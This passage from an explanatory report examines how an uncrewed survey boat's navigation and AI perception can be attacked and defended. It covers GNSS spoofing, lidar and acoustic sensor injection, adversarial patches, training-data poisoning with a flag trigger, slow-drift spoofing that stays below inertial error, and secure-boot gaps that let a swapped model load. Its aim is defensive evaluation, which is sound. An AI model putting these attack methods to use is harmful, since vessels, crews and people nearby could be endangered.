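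Using several antennas can reveal spoofing from a single transmitter. Positions computed from two antennas 100 metres apart on a ship should also be 100 metres apart, but a single spoofing transmitter makes them the same. On the survey boat, the antennas might be only two metres apart, and ordinary errors could hide the difference. Its receiver would have to check whether the signals all arrive from one direction, as they would from a single transmitter, instead of from all over the sky. An attacker can get round this by using several transmitters in different positions, though that takes much more effort. Raymaker and colleagues cite recent research on this kind of attack.

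Checking signal strength is a cheaper way to detect false signals. Halving the distance to a transmitter on land makes its signal four times as strong, while a satellite's signal hardly changes as the boat moves. If a transmitter covers a whole region, its signal will be suspiciously strong for the nearest ships. But an attacker who follows one boat can adjust the power to match a satellite's signal, and reflections or a wet antenna may cause false alarms.

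Many ships cannot use the newer defences. According to Centrum.cz, a lot of marine receivers are about 15 years old and pick up only GPS, on a single frequency, while a smartphone uses several satellite systems. A replacement receiver for a ship needs the right type approval. The builder of a new survey boat has more choice. A receiver that compares GPS with Galileo would force an attacker to imitate both consistently or jam one of them.

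Alternative positioning services avoid GNSS. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes using signals from communication satellites and mobile-phone masts. Satellites are more promising on the open ocean, where masts are of little use. But if the boat takes its position from the same satellites that carry its control link, one jammer could cut off both. eLoran instead uses powerful low-frequency transmitters on land. Its signals are much harder to jam, but it works only where a government has built the stations.

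There is little evidence on how well spoofing defences work on a moving vessel. Raymaker and colleagues describe earlier tests as taking place in controlled settings, and detection rates measured there may not hold on a ship with a rolling deck, a crowded mast and a salt-covered antenna. A buyer should ask for results from sea trials, including the number of false alarms, because a pilot who gets one every day will soon ignore them. OSNMA or a second antenna can show that a signal is false, but the boat then needs another way to find its position.

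## Can AI lookouts be deceived, and does comparing sensors prevent it?

Attackers can deceive an AI lookout, and some methods have worked outside a laboratory. Comparing the camera with radar and AIS defeats many attacks on a single sensor. The comparison is much less effective when several false signals agree with one another, and it can make the detection of a real boat seem unreliable.

An attacker can deceive the sensor, so that the data is false before it reaches the computer, or show a working sensor something that the AI model misreads. These attacks need different remedies. Retraining the model doesn't help against a false radar echo, because the model's output already matches the radar picture. An adversarial patch misleads the model rather than the camera, so a sharper camera won't stop it and may even record the pattern more clearly.

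| Attack | What the attacker needs | Has it worked in the field? |
|---|---|---|
| False radar echo | A floating object that reflects radar, or a transmitter that imitates the radar's signal | Simulated on recordings from a boat |
| Laser light or mirrors against a lidar | A line of sight to the sensor | Yes, on land |
| Sound against a gyroscope | An identical device to study, and a way to get the sound to the sensor | Yes, in flight, with equipment fixed to the drone |
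| Altered camera feed | Access to the images inside the computer | No, only on stored images |
| Adversarial patch | An object in the camera's view, and the model or a similar one to practise on | Yes on drones; only digitally on a boat |
| Poisoned training data | Access to the developer's data, then an object in view | Yes, on an uncrewed boat |

### Echoes, laser pulses and sound

A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. An attacker can transmit a false echo, or float a buoy that produces a real one and send an AIS message that describes the buoy as a ship. In the second case the radar is working properly and the AIS message is false. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists published attacks in which transmitters made false obstacles appear on vehicle radars. A ship's radar has a much longer range and works differently, so those results are only weak evidence of what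 is possible at sea.

A lidar does the same with laser light. If a pulse returns after t seconds, the object is at a distance of c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds later than the real one makes the object appear 15 metres farther away. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor accepts the false pulse because it arrives through the same channel as genuine ones.

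In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false pulses to cause position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical traffic lane, in three popular lidar positioning programs. Such attacks often fail in places with many distinct features, which give the software more to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) improved the success rate in those places by changing the false points over time. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used plain mirrors and no electronics to redirect the lidar's own beams, creating phantom obstacles or hiding real ones.

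The Bolivian boat described earlier uses a laser scanner to plan its route, so it is exposed to this kind of attack. But these experiments took place on land, and keeping a laser or mirror lined up with a small sensor on a rolling boat would be harder.

Sound works against gyroscopes because the type used in drones contains a tiny vibrating structure. Rotation changes the vibration, and so does sound at the structure's natural frequency. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) traces the deliberate use of this effect to a 2015 paper by Son and colleagues. A steady tone makes the reading swing back and forth between left and right, so it disrupts a drone without steering it. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes how such disruption crashed a drone the researchers had built, when its controller tried to correct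 rotation that was not happening.

Later attackers gained some control over the direction of the false rotation. A gyroscope takes readings at fixed intervals, so a very fast vibration caused by sound can look like a slow turn, as a spinning wheel can appear to turn slowly on film. Shifting the timing of the sound reverses the apparent turn. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this technique against a gimbal, the motorised mount that holds a drone's camera steady. The gimbal swung the camera to compensate for the false rotation, and the tracking software often switched from the person it was following to someone nearby.

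The headline success rate of 95.5% counts cases in which the tracker either switched targets or lost its target. It is the average of eleven results, ten of which come from a drone on a workbench. In flight, a commercial drone's own tracker switched targets in 60% of trials and switched or lost its target in 80%. For the flights, the researchers had attached a sound source and a motion sensor to the drone. A loudspeaker that did not touch the drone also worked, but they tested it only on the bench.

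Anyone who can attach equipment to a drone before take-off has simpler ways to sabotage it, so the attack is more interesting for what it shows about trackers. In simulation, a tracker designed to tell similar-looking targets apart switched to the wrong target in 93% to 97% of attacks, while a simpler tracker that relies on motion did so in 56% to 59%. Raising the frame rate from 30 to 60 images a second helped, because the camera moves less between images.

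### How an adversarial input works

A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards any object that scores below a threshold. An attacker only has to push a boat's score below that threshold to hide it.

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how:

X′ = X − ε × sign(∇J(θ, X, y))

X is the original image, θ is the model's internal values, and y is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. J measures how far the model's answer is from y. The gradient, ∇J, shows for each pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower J. The formula changes every pixel's brightness by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that lowers J. Each change may be too small to see, but a high-resolution image has millions of pixels, and all the changes push the model's answer toward y.

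An attacker without a copy of the model can use an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random variants of an image, keeps those that lower the model's score, and repeats the process on them. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes such an attack on the model used by the Bauza, an experimental uncrewed boat at the University of Plymouth. The attack lowered the score for a boat from 0.82 to below the threshold of 0.3. Changing only 50 pixels had limited success, and changing a single pixel was less effective than earlier work on small images had suggested.

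This is an unlikely way to attack a boat at sea. The attacker would have to alter the camera feed inside the vessel as new images arrived, up to 60 times a second. As the researchers point out, someone with that much access could take over the control computer by simpler means.

A patch avoids the problem because it changes the scene instead of the feed. Its designer looks for one pattern that works on average across many images, positions, sizes and angles. A pattern made for one model often works on similar ones, so the attacker may not need access to the victim's model. In the Plymouth test, the detector missed a vessel that had a patch on its wheelhouse.

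That test is weak evidence because the researchers added the patch to the image by computer. Rain, waves and poor light had also lowered the vessel's score to 0.57 before the attack, so the score had less room to drop. A printed patch has to survive printing, weather and the camera's processing. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites work in which differences between cameras strongly affected whether patches kept working.

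### The flag that hid a vessel

The patch test was part of RedAI, a procedure for examining a vessel's AI as an attacker would. The Bauza's AI normally just marks objects on the remote pilot's screen, but it takes control when the link to shore fails. The boat then continues its mission unless the camera shows any object, in which case it stops and waits for the link to return.

An attacker could exploit this simple rule in two ways. Hiding a vessel from the camera could cause a collision, while showing it a false one would stop the boat. In both cases the attacker must jam the link or wait for it to fail, because a person controls the boat until then.

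The most effective RedAI attack targeted the training data, months before any voyage would begin. Walter and colleagues wrote a program that ran from a USB device on a developer's computer and altered the training images and labels. The antivirus software they tested mostly failed to detect it. The trained model worked normally until a vessel displayed a particular multicoloured flag. The model then stopped recognising that vessel, and the uncrewed boat ran into it. The team ran such dangerous tests on a much smaller boat, the Yellow Tin, which had the same AI software and a person controlling the throttle.

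The flag worked from a long distance, and bright flags worked better than ones in marine camouflage. The sun's position mattered a lot. Salt on the camera housing and drops of water weakened the attack, but they also made the model worse at recognising ordinary vessels. The team did not measure these effects separately, so the test cannot show how often the flag would work on a given day.

The study is still good evidence that a physical trigger can work at sea once somebody has tampered with the training data. It is much weaker evidence about printed patches and untouched models. Signed updates would not stop this attack either, because the survey boat's integrator would unknowingly sign the poisoned model. The team also built a program to find poisoned images. Its alarms were right 88% of the time, but it found only 71% of the poisoned images, and the ones it missed may be enough for the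 attack to succeed.

### An umbrella that draws drones closer

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports the best flight tests of a printed pattern. The tests targeted the feature that lets a drone follow a person. The software draws a box around the person and steers the drone to keep the box the same size. An object looks twice as tall from half the distance, so if the box shrinks to half its height, the drone flies in until it is half as far away.

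A person being followed by a drone opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the drone's tracker draw too small a box. Other patterns are designed to make the box keep shrinking as the drone approaches, so that the drone keeps coming closer.

With full knowledge of the tracking model, they could bring a drone to within half a metre every time. But those were not flights. A person carried the drone along the ground until the box returned to its original size. The more realistic tests used three commercial drones whose software the researchers did not know, with ten flights each:

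- The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%. It never came close enough to crash.
- The DJI Neo, which follows at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% of flights.
- The HoverAir, which follows at a similar distance, crashed in 80%.

Ten flights leave a wide margin. Six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

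Only one of the umbrellas deceived the commercial drones, and its pattern looked like a standing person. The trackers may have locked onto it as a picture of a smaller human, and making such a picture would take less skill than optimising a pattern. Xie and colleagues tried printed photographs of the target in their digital tests. The photographs did about as well as the basic patterns in familiar scenes, but considerably worse than the improved patterns when both the person and the place were new.

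The survey boat is less vulnerable to this trick because it can measure distance with radar. A false box could still make it match camera and radar contacts incorrectly, but would not by itself make another vessel seem farther away.

### Three detectors and three checks

The later Plymouth study by Walter and colleagues tried to make an AI system check one sensor against another, as a navigator who doubts a radar echo looks out of the window. The data came from the Bauza, which recorded its radar, AIS, charts and 4K camera in Plymouth Sound between 2022 and 2024. Three small neural networks each examined one source. The radar and AIS networks searched recordings of the display screens for ships and did not process the radio signals themselves.

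Each contact then goes through three checks:

1. Do other sensors report a matching contact where they should?
2. Is it in the same place? The software converts positions on the radar screen into positions in the camera image and allows for some error.
3. Do the details agree? A small radar echo does not fit an AIS message from an oil tanker.

Each check raises or lowers the contact's confidence by a fixed amount. If C is the confidence before the check, δ the size of the adjustment, and s is +1 for a pass or −1 for a failure, the new confidence is:

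C_new = min(max(C + δ × s, 0), 1)

The min and max keep the result between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker broadcasts a false AIS contact with a starting confidence of 0.7, and each of three checks changes that confidence by 0.3. If the contact fails all three, its confidence falls to 0.4, then 0.1, then −0.2, which the rule raises to 0. A real ship that starts at 0.7 and passes all three ends at 1.

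The study also gives a version that adds up all three adjustments and applies the limits once, which can produce a different result. A contact that starts at 0.9, passes the first check and fails the other two ends at 0.4 under the step-by-step rule, because passing the first check cannot raise its value above 1. Under the other version it ends at 0.6. If a developer sets an alarm threshold between those values, the system's behaviour will depend on which version is used, even though the two look like the same method.

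### What the averages show

The numerical tests used mean squared error, where lower is better. For each contact, the researchers squared the difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for a real vessel, 0 for a false one), then averaged the results.

| Test | Without the checks | With the checks | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.17 | 0.12 | None |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | None |
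| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | None |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | None |
| Altered image pixels | 0.50 | 0.32 | JPEG compression, 0.20 |
| Adversarial patch on the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | Training on examples of patches, 0.20 |

The improvement of "up to" 100% against false signals reported in the abstract applies to a single false contact. With three false contacts, the error fell by only a fifth. The square root of 0.51 is about 0.71, so a typical false contact still had a confidence of roughly 0.7 after all the checks, about the same as a single false contact with no checks.

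The most likely explanation is that false contacts can confirm each other. A lone false AIS message has no radar echo to match it, but if there is also a false echo in the right place, the system may accept both. Walter and colleagues argue that more false contacts give the system more information. The error did fall somewhat between three and five false contacts, but it was far higher in both cases than with one.

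An attacker who altered the pixels in the AIS and radar pictures could create false contacts in both at once. Ordinary JPEG compression did better than the checks against this attack because it discards fine detail, including much of the attacker's pattern. But it can also discard a distant boat that is only a few pixels across, and its results varied more from scene to scene. The two defences would probably work well together, as the researchers suggest, but they did not test this.

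The perfect score against patches covers only those that made the camera's detector report boats that were not there, which neither radar nor AIS confirmed. The numerical test did not include patches that hide a real vessel, the kind used in the RedAI work.

The checks also increased average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds on a computer with a powerful graphics card. A slow survey boat could tolerate a somewhat longer delay on its Jetson, but a fast drone might not be able to.

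### The kayak that only the camera sees

Suppose a real wooden kayak crosses the survey boat's path. It has no AIS and its radar echo is faint, so only the camera detects it, with a confidence of 0.7. If the missing radar and AIS contacts count as failures in all three checks, the kayak's confidence score falls to 0, the same as the false AIS contact's.

Walter and colleagues intend to penalise a missing match only where one should exist, which might exempt the kayak. But their formula allows only a pass or a failure. Adding a third value, s = 0 for "cannot tell", would leave the kayak at 0.7. It would also leave a false AIS contact at 0.7 if the attacker placed it beyond radar range, though a contact that far away is less urgent.

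The results for normal conditions show a sign of this problem. The checks reduced the average error on real vessels but increased the standard deviation of the errors from 0.17 to 0.24. Confidence may have fallen for some real vessels while rising for most.

A hiding patch could make matters worse. If it stops the camera from detecting a vessel without AIS, the radar echo is the only remaining evidence of that vessel. The checks might then lower confidence in the radar even though the radar is correct.

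In the study, a remote operator sees the score and the contact is not deleted, which avoids the worst outcome. An uncrewed boat should be equally cautious when nobody is watching. It can slow down for a vessel that only one sensor reports, even if it needs more evidence before turning sharply. An attacker could then delay the boat with cheap decoys, but for a survey boat a delay is much less serious than hitting a kayak.

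### Do sensors fail separately?

The argument for fusion depends on two assumptions: that sensors fail independently, and that one of them, usually the radar, is hard to deceive.

Suppose the camera and the radar each miss 5% of vessels. If the failures are independent, both miss the same vessel in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. Now suppose that heavy rain falls a tenth of the time, and that each sensor misses 40% of vessels in the rain and about 1% otherwise. Each still misses about 5% overall, but both miss the same vessel in about 1.6% of cases, or one in 60, and an attacker can improve the odds of evading both by waiting for heavy rain.

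A single attack signal can also affect several sensors. *Light Commands* (2020) cites work by Nashimoto and colleagues that used sound against software combining an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. On the survey boat, the shared weakness is more likely to be position. A false GNSS position causes a mismatch between radar and AIS, which could make every real ship nearby fail the position check at once. A good fusion program would detect that all the ships had shifted by the same distance in the same direction, and would first treat the boat's own position as the likely error. An intruder on the Jetson could alter the output of all three detectors, whatever the sensors measured.

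Fusion also helps only if no single sensor can override the rest. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes several ways that deceiving the lidar leads to a collision because the fusion relies mainly on lidar. In their RedAI work, Walter and colleagues warn that attackers could create such reliance by blocking some sensors, leaving the system dependent on one they can deceive.

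The assumption about radar is reasonable for a false oil tanker, because the attacker would need to produce an echo of the right size. The researchers argue that floating an object as large as the ship in the AIS message would bring the attacker little benefit. But an attacker who wants to stop or divert a survey boat could use something smaller, such as a buoy paired with an AIS message describing a small boat. The buoy and the message could agree in position and size, and the camera might not distinguish the buoy from a boat at a distance.

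### Why a jump is easier to catch than a drift

Inertial sensors measure the boat's acceleration and rotation without needing an outside signal. Software can add up these measurements to estimate how far the boat has moved since its last known position, a method called dead reckoning. Nagata and colleagues used this method to detect false lidar data and limit the resulting position error.

The weakness is that small errors accumulate. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount b, the position is wrong after t seconds by:

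error = ½ × b × t²

If a cheap sensor has b = 0.01 metres per second squared, its inertial position estimate can be wrong by only half a centimetre after one second. A false GNSS signal that shifts the boat's reported position by 500 metres in that second is therefore obvious.

A patient attacker accelerates the false position at 0.005 metres per second squared, half the sensor's own error. After 100 seconds the false position is drifting at half a metre per second, and the attacker keeps it at that speed.

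| Time since the start | Shift in the false position | Possible inertial error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 25 m | 50 m |
| 10 minutes | 275 m | 1,800 m |
| 1 hour | 1,775 m | 64,800 m |

The shift is always smaller than the error the inertial sensor could have produced by itself, so comparing the sensor with GNSS never gives a clear alarm. The problem may be worse in practice, because navigation software usually uses GNSS to correct the inertial estimate. If the false signal changes slowly enough, the software will treat the difference as sensor error and correct for it.

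A better sensor slows the attacker down but does not remove the problem. If b were a hundred times smaller, an attacker who again used half the sensor's error could move the boat only 324 metres in the first hour. Near land, radar offers a better test because the coastline does not drift. A growing gap between the charted coast and the radar picture reveals a slow shift that the inertial sensors cannot detect.

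### Looking for impossible behaviour

PhyScout applies a similar idea to road vehicles. It picks out fixed points in successive camera images, predicts where they should appear next if the vehicle's reported motion is correct, and measures the average error. A sudden change of position breaks the continuity of the scene, and a gradual one leaves the surroundings slightly out of place. It also looks for objects that appear, vanish, change type or flicker. Xu and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a real vehicle, and report that it detected all the types of attack they tried in under 100 milliseconds, without a graphics processor.

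This method would be harder to use on the survey boat because open water has almost none of the fixed corners and signs that fill streets, and waves would constantly create misleading points. It is more promising in a harbour.

Other checks compare an object's behaviour with the label the model gave it. *That Person Moves Like A Car* describes PercepGuard, which raises an alarm if, for example, an object labelled as a pedestrian has a track like a vehicle's. Its developers report that it detected 99% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate, even when the attacker knew about the defence.

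Xie and colleagues got a very different result. PercepGuard detected their original umbrella attack in 60.7% of cases on average, but only 2.8% after they adapted the pattern so that the false box moved like a pedestrian. The comparison is not entirely fair, because their test used only the boxes from the last ten images, whereas PercepGuard's developers added information such as the vehicle's own speed to resist adapted attacks. Still, the result shows that a good detection rate can fall sharply when attackers adapt to the check.

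A second defence, VOGUES, falsely raised an alarm for 66% of ordinary umbrellas and detected only 52% of the adapted attacks. A drone owner could not rely on its alarms to distinguish these attacks from harmless umbrellas.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose the survey boat meets 1,000 vessels and one of them is fake. A check with PercepGuard's claimed figures would almost certainly catch it, but would also raise about 50 alarms for real vessels, so only about one alarm in 51 would be correct.

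*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports driving tests and resistance to adapted attacks. The system considers both objects and the relationships between them, which should make it harder to falsify one object without creating a contradiction elsewhere. A single boat on an empty sea offers far fewer relationships to check than a busy road.

A vehicle can also check its sensor data against data from other vehicles. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compare lidar scans from neighbouring cars, reasoning that an attacker can usually deceive only one at a time. The method identified each type of attack in simulation. Two survey boats working side by side could compare radar contacts in the same way, if each could verify that the other's messages were genuine. A boat working alone could request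 data from a nearby coastal radar, but in mid-ocean it would have only its own sensors.

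## What does secure boot check, and what does it leave unchecked?

Programs on the boat's Jetson computer compare radar with camera images, and an intruder who can replace those programs can switch the comparison off. Secure boot makes that harder. Whenever the Jetson starts, it checks a chain of signatures that begins in the chip and usually ends at the Linux kernel. The AI program and its model are stored on the main disk and aren't checked unless the boat's builder extends the chain to cover them.

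### From the chip to the disk

Suppose the survey boat has an Orin module and its builder has switched on NVIDIA's signature checks.

| Stage | What the Jetson checks | Who holds the signing key | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM, fixed code in the chip | Nothing; the chain starts here | Nobody | No check to fail |
| Early loaders, MB1 and MB2 | The loaders and their settings table | NVIDIA and the boat's builder | The chip resets and tries another copy, if it has one |
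| UEFI, which starts the operating system | UEFI itself | The builder | The same |
| Kernel and initial file system | Both, with the start-up options and hardware description | The builder, with a second set of keys | UEFI rejects them and may try a fallback copy |
| Main disk | Nothing, unless the builder adds a check | Nobody | The boat starts anyway |

NVIDIA builds the boot ROM into the chip, so no update can change it. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* calls this code the root of trust. The boot ROM needs a key to check signatures. According to the edition for Orin modules, the device maker burns only a 64-byte digest of its public key into fuses, which are one-way switches in the chip. The key comes with the boot software, and the boot ROM computes its digest and uses the key only if the digest matches the fuses. An attacker can supply a different key but cannot feasibly find one with the same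 digest.

MB1 sets up the memory and the chip's security settings, then loads MB2. NVIDIA signs and encrypts MB1 with its own key and supplies it as a finished file, according to its *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow*. *Authentication and Validation of Binaries*, written for NVIDIA's Orin-based car computers, says that MB1 also needs the device maker's signature. Where both signatures are required, a thief who stole only one of the keys could not get a false MB1 past the check.

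The failure behaviour in the table's second row also comes from the car documentation. NVIDIA's *Boot ROM Core Concept* says that a device can hold up to four complete sets of boot software and that the chip tries the next set when booting from one aborts. If none passes, the boat's computer does not start.

UEFI is the same kind of firmware that starts most PCs. The authority of the key in the fuses ends at UEFI, which uses a second set of keys that the builder creates. A platform key authorizes a key exchange key, which authorizes changes to a database of keys for signing software. The second set is easier to maintain because the builder can replace keys in the database through a signed update, while the key in the fuses stays fixed.

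NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot* lists the files that need a signature at this stage: the program that loads the operating system, the kernel, a description of the hardware, a text file of start-up options and the initial file system. The initial file system is a small, temporary set of files that the kernel uses to find and unlock the main disk.

In a forum user's log in *Cannot enable UEFI Secure Boot with RSA4096 at flashing time*, the loader could not verify the kernel's signature and did not start it. Other failures are less visible. A reply to the forum user elhamriothman, in *Secureboot Jetson orin agx testing*, explains that the loader first tries the route that uses the options file, then falls back to a separate kernel partition without checking that file. Someone who tests secure boot by altering the options file could therefore see a normal start and wrongly conclude that nothing had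 checked the file. On Thor modules, from JetPack 7.1, three failed attempts lead to a recovery partition. These fallback copies also need valid signatures.

The main disk is not on NVIDIA's list, so someone could remove an unencrypted drive, replace the AI program and put the drive back without failing any of the checks described so far. A reply to Kralibur in *Jetson Nano Secure Boot* confirms that secure boot on the original Jetson Nano covers only the boot loader, so the kernel is unchecked as well.

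### Why the builder has to switch it on

NVIDIA cannot know in advance whose software a particular boat should accept, so the builder has to create the keys, burn the fingerprint into the chip and sign the boot software. "Supports secure boot" on a data sheet means only that the chip can be set up this way. If the builder installs software without giving NVIDIA's tools a key, the tools leave it unsigned.

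A builder can enable UEFI Secure Boot and leave the fuses blank, but then nothing checks UEFI itself against the builder's key, and someone with physical access to the module could install a version that skips Secure Boot's checks. NVIDIA strongly recommends enabling both UEFI Secure Boot and the fuse-based check.

If the builder enables UEFI Secure Boot while installing the software, turning it off requires reinstalling the software. If somebody enables it later from the running system, an administrator with the right permissions and key file can turn it off. NVIDIA recommends enabling it during installation for production devices. According to the older Orin documentation, only reinstallation can disable it, so a builder who relied on that edition may have boats on which Secure Boot is easier to turn off than intended.

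Each fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In NVIDIA's example, a fuse value of 1 (binary 001) can become 3 (011) or 5 (101) but never 4 (100), because that would require clearing the last bit. A final fuse, SecurityMode, blocks most later writes, which stops anyone from corrupting the fingerprint by setting more of its bits.

Fuse burning is permanent, so an intruder who holds the boat for a night cannot erase the builder's key, and the builder cannot correct a mistake. In *Orin NX*, pinyu.wang described a module that had stopped responding after fuse burning and was told that it might be beyond recovery because the key type and the authentication setting did not match. NVIDIA recommends a trial run that goes through the preparation without burning any fuses.

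A buyer should ask the builder to read the fuses in the delivered boat's Jetson module, using the program included in Jetson Linux. The readout is better evidence than the data sheet of whether secure boot is enabled.

### Five measures for five worries

Secure boot is one of several measures that suppliers tend to mention together, though each deals with a different worry.

| Measure | What the owner wants to know |
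|---|---|
| Secure boot | Did the builder approve the software that starts the computer? |
| Disk encryption | Can somebody who takes the drive read it? |
| Continuous disk checking | Has the system disk changed since the builder released it? |
| Measured boot with remote attestation | Which software did the boat start, as seen from shore? |
| Disabled debug ports | Can somebody with a cable get around the other measures? |

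**Disk encryption.** Nobody is aboard to type a password, so the Jetson has to produce one. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts* describes how a program in a protected part of the processor does this in two steps:

device key = KDF(stored secret, chip number)

passphrase = KDF(device key, disk identifier)

A key derivation function (KDF) makes a new key from an old one in a way that nobody can practically reverse. Because every chip has its own number, the passphrase works only on that boat's Jetson, so a warship's crew could copy the drive but not read it. After the initial file system has fetched the passphrase, it shuts the service down until the next restart, so a program that breaks in later cannot request the passphrase. Canonical's *Full disk encryption with OP-TEE* describes a similar scheme for Ubuntu Core. OP-TEE is the small operating system that runs in the protected area.

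To protect the stored secret, Kaiser advises builders to burn their own secret key into a fuse called OemK1. If a device still uses the default key, an attacker could replace the contents of its protected key store.

Encryption does not help once an intruder is logged in, because the running system decrypts files for every program with permission to read them. NVIDIA says encryption does not protect against stolen passwords or flawed background programs. It presents disk encryption as a defence against tampering as well as theft, but the protection against tampering is limited because the cipher mode, AES-XTS, has no built-in check for changes. Someone who overwrites part of an encrypted drive cannot choose what it will decrypt to, but the Jetson may read the resulting nonsense without detecting the change. An attacker could also restore encrypted blocks copied earlier, which would decrypt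 correctly to old data.

**Continuous disk checking.** U-Boot's *FIT dm-verity Boot Parameters* explains that the Linux feature dm-verity detects such changes with a hash tree. The 6-gigabyte system image divides into about 1.46 million blocks of 4 kilobytes, each with a 32-byte digest. One block can hold 128 digests, so the digests fill 11,445 blocks. The digests of those blocks fill another 90 blocks, whose own digests fit in one. The digest of that single block, called the root digest, covers the whole disk.

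When a program reads a block, the kernel can check it by computing at most four digests, one at each level. The builder puts the 32-byte root digest in a signed start-up file, so the signature covers all 6 gigabytes of the system disk. If any byte changes, a program that reads that part of the disk gets an error.

dm-verity needs the disk to be read-only, which is awkward for a working boat. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, describes a reference system that keeps its main disk read-only and continuously verified but leaves several directories writable, including /etc, where Linux programs usually keep their settings. A builder can check a separate data partition too, but ArchWiki, a community manual for Linux, warns that an administrator can easily disable that check on a running system and that a violation there will not trigger a restart. It adds that dm-verity is useless if an attacker can replace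 the kernel, so it depends on secure boot.

**Debug ports.** A JTAG port lets an engineer pause the processor and read or change its memory. Orin has fuses that disable JTAG and control other debug access. Texas Instruments' *Secure Boot* lists more measures for makers who use the company's chips, including removing debug programs, preventing the boot loader from reading settings from a file and blocking fallback to other boot modes. All these measures also make it harder for the builder's own engineers to diagnose a failed unit.

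### What the shore can learn

Secure boot either starts the computer or refuses. It gives the pilot no evidence of which release is running, and Nordmark points out that a device can keep starting an image with known flaws indefinitely and still pass every check. Measured boot adds a record. As each component loads, a security module called a TPM updates a register:

new value = H(old value, digest of the component)

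H is a digest function. Software cannot write a chosen value into the register, only add another measurement to it, and a different component or a different order gives a different result. For remote attestation, the boat and the shore then go through four steps:

1. The shore sends a random number.
2. The boat's TPM signs the register values together with that number.
3. The shore checks the signature against the boat's identity certificate. The random number prevents an attacker from sending an old report.
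4. The shore compares the values with those it expects for the release.

NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* describes a tool that calculates the expected value for the early boot software, including MB2, OP-TEE and UEFI. UEFI records later measurements in a log. The owner can compare the values by hand or use an attestation server such as Keylime. A report is much smaller than a software update, so it is easy to send over the satellite link. It is harder to keep a correct list of expected values for every combination of module and release in the fleet.

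JetPack 6.1 introduced a firmware TPM, which NVIDIA presents as a way to get attestation, a signed report of the device's software, without extra hardware. The TPM runs inside OP-TEE, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*. Because OP-TEE is also part of the software that the report describes, an attacker who controlled it might be able to sign a false report. A separate TPM chip would keep its signing key out of the processor, though compromised boot code could still send the chip false measurements.

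A separate TPM chip comes with an identity certificate from its manufacturer. With a firmware TPM, the device maker has to install a certificate on each device during manufacture, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* documentation. An owner who wants attestation on boats already at sea without that certificate may have to wait until they return to port.

Updates can change this identity. NVIDIA says that moving from Jetson Linux 36.4.4 to 38.4 or later changes how the TPM generates one type of identity key. The builder has to keep the old TPM software, switch to another key type or issue new certificates. Otherwise, a boat that nobody has tampered with could fail attestation after a routine upgrade.

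### What stays outside

With every measure in the table working, an attacker still has several ways to affect the boat:

- Signed code can contain flaws. In the case Kaiser describes, NVIDIA's correctly signed start-up code read a settings file that nothing had checked.
- An intruder can break in after start-up and change programs in memory. If the Jetson starts in port and runs for a six-week voyage, its last boot check may be 42 days old. A restart would clear out an intruder who lives only in memory.
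- Settings files often have to stay writable. Raising the detector's confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.95 would make the survey boat ignore many real vessels without any change to the model.
- A false GNSS signal or an adversarial patch reaches genuine software through its normal inputs.
- Model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, may be in a writable area so that the owner can update them often.

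### A different model under the same name

Suppose the survey boat has all five measures and keeps its 50-megabyte model on a writable data partition. An intruder logs in with a stolen maintenance password and replaces the model with one that ignores any vessel flying a particular flag, like the one Walter and colleagues trained. The new file has the old file's name and format. At the next start:

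1. The boot ROM and loaders find valid signatures on the boot software.
2. UEFI finds valid signatures on the kernel and initial file system.
3. The protected program supplies the passphrase and the disk opens. The intruder wrote the file through the running system, so the disk encrypted it like any other.
4. dm-verity finds the system disk unchanged.
5. The TPM reports the same values as the day before, and the shore lists the boat as healthy.
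6. The AI program loads the intruder's model.

None of the checks has malfunctioned. They simply don't cover the file.

A signed manifest for the model would catch the replacement. The integrator signs the model's digest and version number, and puts the matching public key on the verified system disk. Before each use, the AI program reads the model into memory, computes its digest and compares it with the manifest. The intruder's file has a different digest, and the intruder doesn't have the private key needed to sign a new manifest. The program therefore rejects the file, loads a spare model from the system disk and alerts the pilot.

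The program must load the same bytes that it checked. If it checks the file and then opens it again to load it, an intruder can swap the file in between. Checking a 50-megabyte model takes a tenth of a second, assuming the device computes the digest at 500 megabytes per second.

The program can also add the model's digest to a TPM register, so that operators on shore can see which model each boat loaded. If they keep their list of approved models current, they could detect when an intruder has restored an old but genuine model. The manifest should also cover the detection threshold and other safety settings, because an intruder could otherwise change those instead.

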